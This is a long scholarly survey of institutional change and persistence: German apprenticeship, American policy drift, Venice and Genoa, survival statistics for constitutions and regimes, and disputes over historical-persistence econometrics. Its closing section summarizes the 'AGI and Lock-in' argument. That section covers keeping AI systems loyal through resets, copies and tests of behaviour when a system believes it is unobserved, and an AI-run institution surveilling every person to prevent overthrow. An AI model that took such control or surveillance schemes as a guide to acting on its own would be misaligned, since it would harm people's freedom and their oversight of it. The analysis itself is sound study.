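Firms and chambers resumed training soon after Germany's defeat in 1945, and by October 1950 West Germany had more than a million registered apprentices. Laws of 1953 and 1956 required the chambers to include employees in decisions about training, and the Vocational Training Law of 1969 gave unions more influence over the content of training. In 1984 unions and employers agreed on new descriptions for every metalworking occupation, during the industry's biggest strike since the war. The system had started as a defense against organized labor, but by then it was one of the main areas in which labor and business cooperated.

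Thelen calls the creation of industrial training alongside craft training a case of layering, and the entry of the unions a case of conversion. Self-reinforcement explains part of this history, since the certificates gave unions and machine builders a reason to want a place in the system. It doesn't explain why the system changed so much after they joined. Thelen concludes that institutions rarely survive great upheavals without changing.

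Two parts of the history fit the gradual account less well. Industry had lobbied for its own certificates for more than thirty years, but it got them from a dictatorship that had just crushed most opposition, which looks more like a critical juncture than slow change. The law of 1897 also resembles a juncture, because it closed off the path that British unions took. Thelen notes that a single case can't rigorously test rival theories.

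Thelen also suggested that the system might now be drifting. It adapted poorly to the decline of manufacturing, and some training has become more specific to individual firms, as the coal and steel companies had wanted in the 1920s.

### Drift in American social policy

In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) argues from the case of the United States that drift can also be a deliberate strategy. Pierson had found in 1994 that most American and British social programs survived the conservative governments of the 1980s, because they were popular and had powerful groups to defend them. Hacker agrees that most American programs survived but argues that they covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced.

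Much of the change took place in private benefits. American employers provide many workers with health insurance and pensions, which the government subsidizes and regulates. After adjusting for taxes, these benefits made up more than a third of the country's social spending in 1995. As employers covered fewer low-paid workers, families bore more of the risk themselves, although Congress had not abolished any major health or pension program.

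In the early 1990s, reformers tried to make up for the loss of protection by extending health coverage, but a coalition of conservatives and affected industries defeated them. Hacker counts the defeat as a decision because it changed how much protection people had, though a researcher who counted only changes in the law would record nothing.

Almost every law becomes outdated in some way, so a researcher could find drift nearly anywhere. Hacker accepts that some of it is accidental. The evidence that drift was a deliberate strategy is strongest where someone proposed an update and opponents organized to stop it. Ordinary legislation can partly reverse drift even after decades, as it did when Congress expanded health coverage in 2010.

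### Discretion and vetoes

Mahoney and Thelen's theory depends on the premise that people with interests of their own carry out the rules. No rule is precise enough to cover every situation, so someone has to decide, for example, whether an unemployed person is "actively seeking work". The people who decide often didn't write the rule, and they may want it to do something different. Automated enforcement would call the theory's premise into question.

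The Civil Rights Act of 1964 shows how much a law's effects can depend on enforcement. It created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with workplace discrimination, but Congress deliberately kept the commission weak to get the bill passed. According to the political scientist Robert Lieberman, officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. The result was one of the strongest affirmative action systems in the world.

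Discretion can also defeat a law's purpose. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux laws to strengthen unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions became weaker. In Kenya, swindlers exploited public trust in a new system of land titles by selling fake documents, and together these frauds destroyed that trust. Politicians let the fraud continue and offered to protect people's property in return for political support.

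Mahoney and Thelen predict which kind of change is likely based on how easily an institution's defenders can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing its rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering, by people who follow the rules but secretly want to replace them | Drift, by people who exploit the institution while depending on its survival |
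| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement, by open opponents | Conversion, by opportunists who use whatever the rules allow |

Strong vetoes protect the old rules and the established way of applying them. They are less useful for blocking additions, and they can't force anyone to keep the rules up to date, so change tends to happen through layering, as new rules are added to old ones, or drift, as the old rules become outdated. Where vetoes are weak, opponents can replace the rules. But if the rules are vague, it may be easier to keep them and change what they mean.

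German machine builders fit the prediction well. The craft chambers could block changes to their system, and the law was clear about who could issue certificates, so the machine builders set up a second system alongside the first.

Other cases fit badly, including some of Mahoney and Thelen's own. They expect reinterpretation where vetoes are weak, but they illustrate it with civil rights law and the commerce clause of the Constitution in the United States, which is famous for its many vetoes. They point out, fairly, that someone with a veto over one institution may have none over another, but researchers then have to measure the vetoes for each institution before they look at how it changed, or the prediction can never fail. The Japanese electoral districts are also a problem, because the number of seats in each district was exact and left officials no discretion, yet it drifted because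 nobody could adjust it without a new law. Strict enforcement may therefore prevent conversion without preventing drift.

### Institutions that strengthen or undermine themselves

Economists who use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others do, have trouble explaining gradual institutional change. They usually describe a stable institution as self-enforcing, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to depart from it. It is hard to see why that would stop being true unless something outside the institution changed.

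Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that an institution can slowly change the conditions it depends on, such as a city's wealth or people's loyalty to their families. They call these conditions quasi-parameters. People treat quasi-parameters as fixed when they decide what to do, but over decades the institution alters them. An institution is self-reinforcing if these changes allow it to survive in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. Even a self-undermining institution can work normally for a long time, because behavior changes only when some condition passes a threshold.

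Their main comparison is between medieval Venice and Genoa. Both cities grew rich from Mediterranean trade, and in both, powerful clans had agreed to cooperate but were tempted to seize control. In Genoa, each clan held back mainly because of its rivals' military strength.

A simple calculation shows how such a peace can undermine itself. Suppose that a clan attacks when its chance of winning, multiplied by the extra wealth it would get from controlling the city, is greater than the cost of fighting. If the chance is one half, the extra wealth is 100 units and the cost is 60, the expected gain from an attack is only 50, so the clan keeps the peace. But peace helps trade grow, which increases the wealth that the winner would get. Once that wealth exceeds 120 units, the clan attacks, even though it is no stronger or more hostile than before.

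Before 1154, Genoa's clans cooperated without any serious threat from outside. Then the Holy Roman Emperor, Frederick Barbarossa, tried to regain control of northern Italy, which gave the clans another reason to stay united, and the city's trade expanded. In 1164 wars in Germany drew the emperor away, and Genoa soon fell into a long civil war. The outside threat was then as low as it had been before 1154, so it can't by itself explain why the earlier peace didn't last. Greif and Laitin attribute the difference to changes inside Genoa, which had become more lucrative to control and whose clans had spent years building fortresses and recruiting followers.

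In 1194 the clans agreed to hire an outsider, called a *podestà*, to govern for a year with his own soldiers and judges. If one clan attacked, he would help the others. This threat was believable because the city paid him at the end of his term, and a clan that had seized power would have had no reason to pay him. The arrangement restored order for a time, but the clans still had reason to arm in case it failed. They formed larger alliances under common surnames, wealthy commoners excluded from power organized their own faction, and the system eventually collapsed.

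Venice had also suffered from fighting between clans, who competed for the office of doge, the city's ruler. From 1032 on, the Venetians surrounded the doge with councils and shared the profits of office widely. They eventually chose the doge through a long series of lotteries and committees, with no more than one member of a family on any committee. Any clan that tried to seize power could expect all the others to fight it. In the calculation above, if this opposition cut a clan's chance of winning from one half to one tenth, the prize would have to exceed 600 units for an attack to be worthwhile. Clans also had less reason to build fortresses or recruit private followers, so they weakened over time and the peace became more secure.

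The Venetian republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797, but it did not stay the same. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, find that, starting in 1297, a small group of very rich merchants shut out political and economic competitors and made seats in the Great Council hereditary. Greif and Laitin describe the Venetian arrangement as sharing power fairly among the important clans, but these changes made it much more exclusive. Peace lasted while openness declined, so whether the institution persisted depends partly on which of the two a researcher means.

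Greif and Laitin also criticize Pierson's account of increasing returns for not specifying which condition changes to make an institution more secure. They give the example of public pensions. A successful pension system may help people live longer and give them less reason to have many children. With more retirees and fewer workers, each worker gets a worse deal, so the returns fall. But retirees vote, so political support for pensions may rise. An institution can therefore become harder to remove while its benefits shrink.

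Hindsight is a problem here too, because a historian who knows that a city collapsed can easily call its institutions self-undermining. The claim is stronger if the historian can measure the supposed causes independently of the collapse, for example by counting fortified houses, and show that they changed first.

### Junctures without stability

In *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence*, Bernhard draws attention to cases in which the institution chosen at a juncture does not last and another juncture follows. Germany between 1918 and 1949 is an obvious candidate. In 31 years it went from a monarchy to a republic, a dictatorship, military occupation, and finally two rival states.

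German apprenticeship kept its basic structure through the same period. It may have survived partly because each new regime needed skilled workers and had more urgent things to replace. Requiring a critical juncture to leave a legacy excludes most of the choices that failed, so studies that define the term this way can show how institutions persist, but not how often new ones do.

Johannes Gerschewski's *Explanations of Institutional Change* (2021) sorts these arguments by whether the cause of a change lies inside or outside the institution and whether the change is sudden or gradual. Scholars had mostly paired outside causes with sudden change and inside causes with gradual change, neglecting the other two combinations, which are also plausible. The movement of Japanese voters to the cities, for example, was an outside cause that worked gradually. A party whose members stay only because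 they expect others to stay can collapse suddenly from within.

### How incumbents resist slow change

Capoccia, who defends the older view, accepts in *When do institutions “bite”?* that researchers have found plenty of evidence for both abrupt and gradual change, and thinks arguing over which is more typical misses the point. He worries that if people can always reinterpret an institution or build a coalition against it, the institution itself explains very little. He therefore asks when institutions help their defenders resist such pressure.

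One defense of an institution is cultural. People may come to regard the categories it establishes as natural or right, and disapprove of anyone who departs from them. German training may be an example, although Capoccia does not use it. The union officials responsible for training after 1945 had often earned craft certificates themselves, and Thelen reports that they held a traditional idea of what a skilled occupation was. They joined employers in warning against making training too bookish, and did not challenge the firm's central role.

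Incumbents' other defense is to control when reform comes up for decision. Reform coalitions are hard to keep together and public interest fades, so incumbents who control the timing can wait until the coalition against them has fallen apart. Something like this happened in Germany in the 1920s. The unions and machine builders were close to agreement in 1921, but no law followed, and by 1929 the national organization of the chambers of industry and commerce could say that there was no urgent need for one. Inflation and the unions' decline also helped the opponents of reform. It took until 1969 for the unions to win part of what they had demanded in 1919.

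Both accounts can be true of the same institution. A juncture may rule out some options for a long time, while people gradually change how they use the ones that remain. Slow change can also prepare the next juncture, as it did in Genoa. The remaining disagreement is often about how much an institution can change and still count as persisting, and Capoccia points out that this depends on what a researcher takes to be its core. If the core of the 1897 law was training inside firms under the supervision of compulsory chambers, its legacy has lasted for more than a century, but if it was the plan to use craftsmen against organized labor, the legacy had ended by the time unions helped to run the system.

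## Statistical studies of how long institutions and their effects last

In statistical studies, researchers list all the institutions of one kind and measure how long each one survived. They apply one rule to every case to decide how much an institution can change before it counts as having ended. The rule may fit some cases badly, but the list includes institutions that failed early and that historians seldom study.

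People often confuse how long an institution lasts with how long its effects last. From 1573 to 1812, Spanish officials forced communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send men to the mines, and some economists think this system was still making people poorer almost two centuries after it ended. An institution can also outlast its effects, as when a law stays in force long after inflation has destroyed the value of the benefit it provides.

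### The arithmetic of survival

If institutions have a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, half are gone in 69 years. If 23,000 of them started together, about one would last a thousand years by luck. Someone who studied only the survivor might credit its design for its long life, although it had faced the same risk as the others.

Small differences in the yearly hazard rate have large effects over long periods. At 0.1 percent a year, about 37 percent of institutions last a thousand years. For an institution to have at least a 50 percent chance of lasting a million years, the span some writers on AI have in mind, the rate must be no higher than about 7 in 10 million a year.

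### Constitutions, regimes and associations

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to identify every written national constitution since 1789 and found 792. They count a constitution as ended when a government suspends it or replaces it without following its amendment procedure. They estimate that half of constitutions end by age 18 and that only 19 percent reach age 50. The estimates account for the 192 constitutions still in force when the study ended, whose full lifespans were not yet known.

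Constitutions lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe but about 10 in Africa. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a count by Ginsburg and Melton in which only 14 of about 900 constitutions had lasted 100 years. That share understates a constitution's chance of lasting a century, since many countries had adopted theirs less than a century earlier. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

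Some of the longest-lived constitutions lasted because they were easy to change. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution with a fairly easy amendment procedure has a 70 percent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 percent for one that is fairly hard to amend. This finding depends partly on their rule that an amended constitution is still the same constitution. South Korea has completely overhauled its constitution several times by amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. Counting every overhaul as an ending would make flexible constitutions look less durable.

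The study also provides evidence on how often a shock produces a critical juncture. A coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution will end, and defeat in war raises it by about half, but Elkins and colleagues find that more than half of constitutions survive such shocks. Constitutions and regimes often end at different times. Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlasted his dictatorship in Chile. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule.

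The measured duration of authoritarian government depends heavily on whether one counts leaders, regimes or whole periods without democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identify 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group provides the leaders and who influences policy. A regime can therefore survive the fall of its leader, and a country can pass from one autocratic regime to another without becoming a democracy. Iran did so in 1979, when clerics replaced the monarchy.

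Autocratic leaders lasted about seven years on average before being removed, while the median autocratic regime lasted 14 years. The median unbroken period of autocracy, which may include several regimes, lasted 23 years in one older dataset and 28 in another. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so autocracy can persist in a country through changes of regime.

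Private associations have also lasted a long time. Pierson cites a study by Theda Skocpol that covers 58 of them. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept a mass membership for at least fifty years. But Skocpol included only associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of Americans, or half that share for groups open to one sex. This excludes thousands of clubs that never grew so large, many of which probably closed early. The threshold also creates a bias in the other direction, because an association that falls below it may still have a large membership.

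The table converts these durations into the constant yearly risk that would produce them.

| Institution | Observed duration | Equivalent yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | Half gone by 18 years | 3.8% |
| Autocratic regimes | Median of 14 years | 4.8% |
| Military and personal dictatorships | Median of 8 years | 8.3% |
| Unbroken periods of autocracy | Median of 23 or 28 years | 3.0% or 2.4% |
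| Large US associations founded before 1900 | A quarter still large after about a century | 1.4% |

Even the lowest of these risks is about 20,000 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting a million years. This comparison assumes that the risk stays constant, but Pierson's account of path dependence gives a reason to expect it to fall over time.

### Whether the risk falls with age

A constitution's risk of ending seems to fall slightly with age. The survival figures imply an average yearly risk of about 3.8 percent up to age 18 and about 3.0 percent from then until 50. If the earlier risk had continued, 15 percent of constitutions would have reached 50 rather than 19 percent.

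The detailed pattern is uncertain. In the 2007 study, the risk peaked at around ages 10 and 35, and constitutions didn't become clearly safer until almost 50. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) gives a later estimate from the same researchers, in which the risk peaks once, at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, and falls to about 20 by age 50. These rates look too low. If the risk never exceeded 2.7 percent a year, about 60 percent of constitutions would reach 19, but *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the book that contains the estimate, reports that only half last longer than that. The later estimate is therefore better evidence that the risk declines than of how high it is.

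The average risk across a group of institutions can fall over time even if no institution becomes safer as it ages. Geddes and colleagues estimate that monarchies have a yearly risk of ending of about 2 percent, and military regimes 13 percent. Suppose that 100 of each start together and that these risks never change. The average risk is 7.5 percent in the first year. After twenty years, about 67 monarchies and 6 military regimes remain, and the average risk is only 2.9 percent. The average has fallen because most of the military regimes have ended, while the risk to each remaining regime is unchanged.

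Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing institutions of the same type in similar countries. Elkins and colleagues allow for wealth, ethnic divisions, the level of democracy and several features of each constitution, and still conclude that the risk mostly declines with age. But they can't measure everything that makes one constitution stronger than another, so some of the decline may still come from the early loss of weak ones.

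In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguishes democracies that have consolidated from those that are fragile but have survived through favorable circumstances. A long record of democracy is good evidence of consolidation only if fragile democracies would probably have failed by then. Svolik finds that a country's level of economic development helps predict whether its democracy consolidates, but not when an unconsolidated democracy will fall.

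Age may also protect an institution against some dangers and not others. In a later study, *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), Svolik found that new democracies grow more secure against military coups as they age, but not against elected leaders who take more power than the rules allow. Tunisia's democracy, for example, fell to its elected president, Kais Saied. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Chronology of Constitutional Events v6 Out Now!* lists the new constitution that followed in 2022, which replaced one that was eight years old.

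Lasting dangers limit how far an institution's total risk can fall. If a young democracy faces a 3 percent yearly risk from coups and a 1 percent risk from its own leaders, the total is about 4 percent. If the risk of coups disappeared, the total would still be 1 percent, and half of such democracies would be gone within 69 years. An institution's long-run prospects therefore depend mainly on the dangers that don't diminish with age.

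Age itself could make a regime safer. In a model by Buchheim and Ulbricht, people outside the government don't know how vulnerable it is. Each year without a revolt or a reform is evidence that it is strong, so they become less willing to rebel. A statistician might also take long survival as a sign of strength, but these people act on that inference, which lowers the risk. After a successful revolt, people expect the new regime to be weak, which makes another change more likely. The model therefore predicts long calm periods and clusters of upheaval.

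Long-range forecasts depend on how the risk changes at much greater ages, and almost nothing is known about that. Suppose a constitution is 50 years old and its yearly risk of ending is 2 percent. If the risk stays at 2 percent, the chance of reaching 1,000 years is about 1 in 200 million. If the risk keeps falling in proportion to age, so that it is 1 percent at 100 and 0.1 percent at 1,000, the chance is 1 in 20. Elkins and colleagues stop their analysis of risk by age at 50 because too few constitutions live longer, so their estimates can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

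### Three studies of lasting effects

Economists and political scientists usually study effects that outlast an institution by testing whether a historical difference between regions or countries predicts a present one. Three well-known examples concern colonial property rights, forced labor in Peru, and American slavery.

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tested whether secure property rights make countries richer. A correlation wouldn't settle the question, because rich countries can also afford better courts. They needed a factor that had influenced colonial institutions but had no other connection with present income, and they chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. They argued that many Europeans settled where they could survive and demanded institutions that protected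 their property. In colonies where disease killed them, colonial powers set up small administrations to extract wealth, and the governments that took over at independence often kept the same structures.

"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" found that, across 64 former colonies, higher settler mortality predicted weaker protection against expropriation in the late twentieth century, and weaker protection predicted lower income. It estimated that the gap in property protection between Nigeria and Chile was enough to produce a roughly sevenfold difference in income per person. The argument requires that early institutions survived in some form and that disease had no other lasting effect on income.

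Melissa Dell's 2010 study, *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts just inside and just outside part of the boundary of the mita, a forced-labor system that lasted from 1573 to 1812. The mita required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. The land and people on either side of this stretch of the boundary had been similar before the system began. In the early 2000s, household consumption was about 25 percent lower on the inside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

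If the gap between the two sides of the boundary had closed by 1 percent a year after the forced labor ended in 1812, only about 15 percent of it would have remained by 2001. To leave the 25 percent loss that Dell found, the original gap would have had to be nearly seven times as large, which isn't plausible. So if the estimate is right, something kept the gap from closing, or widened it, after 1812.

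In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen found that white people in Southern counties where enslaved people made up a large share of the population in 1860 are more likely today to identify as Republicans, oppose affirmative action, and express resentment toward Black Americans. Many of these counties still have large Black populations, but the researchers found that a constant cause, such as white residents reacting to present conditions, could not account for the pattern. They argue that after the Civil War, white Southerners had economic and political reasons to reinforce racist norms to control newly freed people, and that families and communities then passed these attitudes down.

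### The dispute over the settler data

The economist David Albouy challenged the settler mortality figures in a 2012 comment. He found that the researchers had no rates for 36 of the 64 countries and had used rates from other countries instead, sometimes on weak or conflicting evidence. They had also combined death rates for soldiers in barracks, soldiers on campaign and forced laborers, although campaigning and forced labor were much more dangerous. Once Albouy allowed for these problems, the relationship between mortality and property rights was no longer reliable.

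Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied in the same journal. They agreed that a few extremely high mortality rates might have too much influence, but found that capping those rates left their conclusions intact or strengthened them. They called it arbitrary to discard the figures for Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60 percent of their sample, when there was other evidence of how many Europeans had died there. They also argued that Albouy had classified campaigns inconsistently, and that modest corrections undermined his result.

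Albouy was right that many observations were not independent, because several countries shared one mortality figure. The reply shows that some ways of correcting the data preserve the finding, but the exact estimate is unreliable because it depends on how historians classify a few military expeditions. A later criticism would apply even if every death rate were accurate.

### Nearby places as independent evidence

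Neighboring places tend to resemble each other in climate, wealth, religion and much else. If one town had many monasteries in 1500 and votes conservatively today, the same may be true of the next town, so the second town adds little new evidence. Treating the two as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Broad geographical trends can also produce strong correlations between things that did not affect each other. In Italy, for example, many things change from north to south.

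Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the problem with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square map. They give each town two values, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome", which they generate separately so that neither can affect the other. Nearby towns get such similar values that, for estimating an average, the 250 towns contain about as much information as 12 independent ones.

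Researchers usually judge such a relationship by its t-statistic, the size of the estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 normally counts as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 5 percent of the time. Conley and Kelly repeated their simulation many times with no real relationship in the data. Without a correction for location, 38 percent of the t-statistics were above 2 and 8 percent were above 4. A researcher would need a value of about 4.4 to keep the chance of a false positive below the usual 5 percent.

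Morgan Kelly had been applying this criticism to published work for several years. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), Kelly replaced the historical variable in 27 studies with artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the artificial data often fitted the modern outcome better than the real variable did. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly then added basic controls for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

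Conley and Kelly re-examined one leading result from each of 30 studies, including the three described above. They first added simple controls, such as world region or latitude and longitude, and ten of the 30 results lost significance. In their full procedure, they replaced these with more flexible controls for location, divided the map into a few large areas, usually four, and treated only those areas as independent. Two of the 30 results were then significant at the usual 5 percent level, and two more at the 10 percent level.

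The table gives the p-value for each of the three studies. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the study's if there were no real relationship. For the settler study, Conley and Kelly tested only the link between mortality and property rights.

| Study | Original method | Simple controls for location | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settler mortality and property rights | Below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
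| Peru's forced labor and consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| American slavery and Southern politics | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.20 |

The settler result is the most affected, because controlling for location cuts the estimate by more than half. The estimate is then insignificant even with conventional standard errors, which are less strict than the final test. The result for Southern politics is unchanged by simple controls and loses significance only under the full procedure.

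Two significant results out of 30 is close to the 1.5 that chance alone would produce on average at a 5 percent error rate. But that doesn't show that history has no lasting effects. With only four independent areas, a t-statistic has to reach about 3.2 to be significant, so the test would miss many real effects of moderate size. Conley and Kelly acknowledge that their confidence intervals may be wider than necessary, and say they are not trying to disprove individual studies, each of which contains more evidence than the one result they tested.

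Controls for location can also remove part of a real effect. If disease led colonial powers to create extractive institutions across most of West Africa, a comparison that mostly ignores differences between world regions discards much of the evidence for that claim. But without such controls, researchers cannot separate the effect of the institutions from the effects of everything else that distinguishes West Africa from North America. The available data may not be enough to settle the question.

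The criticism in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (*Journal of International Economics*, 2025) applies most strongly to studies that compare whole countries, which differ in many ways at once. Broad trends are less likely to distort a study of a boundary, because it compares places close together, but neighboring places also tend to resemble each other, and the evidence comes from a single boundary. Dell's design remains the most convincing of the three, though the size of the effect is less certain than it seemed from the original estimate.

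Conley and Kelly also divided the data for 27 studies into large areas and estimated a simplified version of each relationship within every area. In 18 of the studies, at least one area showed the opposite of the overall result. The simplified versions leave out most of the original controls, so the reversals may not all be real. Still, when a historical cause appears to help one region and harm another, the general claim that history matters is not enough to explain the results.

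### What a correlation across centuries leaves out

Studies of hundreds of districts can allow for more rival causes at once than comparisons of eight or five countries. A boundary can also divide places almost at random, a condition Waldner found missing from most work on critical junctures. If places that were alike before an event differ long afterwards, the event is a plausible reason. But such a comparison can't show how open the original decision was. Spanish officials may have had little choice about forcing people into the mines and still have changed the region for centuries.

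These studies often leave out the mechanism, which is their most important omission. Collier and Munck consider this quantitative research relevant to critical junctures because it tests for long-lasting effects. But a legacy in their sense also needs a mechanism of reproduction, and a correlation between conditions in 1700 and outcomes in 2000 doesn't show what happened in between. The effect may have been steady, faded and returned, or begun only in the twentieth century.

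Places that were deadly to settlers could be poorer today for three reasons, only one of which depends on institutions reproducing themselves. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argued in 2004 that Europeans brought their education and skills as well as their institutions, and that these may have done more to make the colonies rich. Malaria is also still common in many places where it once killed settlers, so it could be a constant cause in Stinchcombe's sense. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson responded to the disease explanation by arguing that local adults had often acquired immunity that Europeans lacked.

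Dell went further than most by looking for the intermediate steps. Colonial officials had restricted large estates inside the mita area so that landowners would not compete with the mines for workers. Dell argues that large landowners outside the area had secure property and enough influence to get roads built. Districts inside it had less schooling in the past, and they still have poorer road connections and a larger share of subsistence farmers. Other researchers can check this mechanism, for example by comparing road networks at several dates. It is unexpected because scholars blame large estates for poverty in much of Latin America.

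For decades after the Civil War, most white voters in the American South supported the Democrats, including in the counties where slavery had been most common. White residents of those counties are now especially likely to be Republicans. Party loyalty therefore can't be what persisted. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen say that racial attitudes persisted and that voters changed parties when the parties' positions on race changed. This is plausible, but surveys of such attitudes cover only the later part of the period, so the evidence for the first several decades has to come from indirect signs, such as local laws and racial violence.

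## The argument that AI could make institutions permanent

The institutions in these statistics lasted decades or, at most, a few centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make institutions last for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

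They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. Its goal might be to keep government democratic, to enforce a ban on certain weapons, or to uphold a particular religion. The argument has three premises: people could store the goal without losing any information, they could build AI systems that keep pursuing it, and a dominant institution could prevent any disruption.

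Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible. They do not claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, or that anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anyone would want an institution that its founders could not change later. They also do not claim that the distant future depends heavily on present choices, since people who thought for long enough might reach similar conclusions about what is good.

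They do give one general reason to expect some kind of permanence eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one in the end. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance is 63 percent within a thousand years and above 99.99 percent within ten thousand. The same arithmetic normally suggests that institutions will not last. It favors permanence only if permanent states are possible, which the three premises have to establish.

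### Storing a goal without loss

Writing preserves ideas for a long time but leaves out most of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have said about a technology they had never heard of. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind instead of a text, which could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could run the stored mind and ask it.

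Computers occasionally make errors, but keeping several copies of the data and following the majority makes errors very rare. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. Engineers have more efficient methods, and similar ones work for calculations. With the simplest of these, the extra hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion doubles it.

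These methods assume that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a building would destroy every copy inside. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Finnveden and colleagues call this premise solid, and it seems to be. But it guarantees only that a record of the goal survives. A law can remain in force for a century while the people applying it use it for another purpose, so most of the difficulty is in the second premise.

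### Keeping AI systems loyal to the goal

Finnveden and colleagues call an AI system aligned with a goal if it pursues the goal competently and departs from it only by accident. They accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people. But they expect the problem to be solvable with enough time and investment.

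One reason is that the founders of such an institution would face an easier problem than a company competing to build the most capable AI. Human-level systems would be enough. The institution could ban rival systems, so it could use safety checks that are slow and expensive. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a system that enforces a weapons ban must stop every serious violation, but it could decide some borderline cases differently than its designers would have.

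AI systems might also be easier to vet than human officials, who care about their own survival and status. Testers could put thousands of copies of a system through simulated crises and examine the computations inside it. They could also alter its beliefs to see what it would do if it were certain nobody was testing it.

An AI system that starts out loyal may still change. Error correction protects a program from damage, but it cannot prevent changes that come from processing new information correctly. To be useful, an AI system has to keep learning. If its goals are mixed up with its knowledge, as human goals seem to be, learning could also change its goals.

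Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a version it had already tested. If a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it. For important decisions, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, or all technological and social change.

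They think it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift in these ways. They are less certain of this premise than of the other two, and admit that they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

### Preventing disruption

The third premise concerns what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, one that has uncontested military and economic power, can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in control.

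Even a small risk of natural disaster adds up over such periods. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per century that a natural disaster will destroy humanity or permanently end civilization. If that risk stayed constant, civilization would have only about a 37 percent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution run by AI would be much harder to destroy, partly because germs would not affect it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

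The institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a human-level AI system watches every person all the time. They estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or roughly $88,000 per person per year. The world could not have afforded that for everyone. But computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade in the past, so after another decade the yearly cost per person might be between about $300 and $15,000. They also expect AGI to make society much richer.

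They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or leaving to settle space on their own. They are most uncertain about whether a highly centralized world would be vulnerable to a single cyberattack. They also make an exception for alien civilizations, which might be just as powerful, but the models they cite suggest that contact is probably billions of years away.

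Finnveden and colleagues consider this premise solid too. However, it assumes an institution that is already dominant. No state has ever dominated the whole world, and achieving that dominance may be the hardest political step.

They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could accept complete stagnation. Lasting for trillions of years would require leaving Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for that long, and say their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

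### Why earlier governments did not last

Past governments have been unstable, which seems to count strongly against this argument. Finnveden and colleagues reply that four things caused the instability and that each could become much weaker. They do not claim that these were the only causes.

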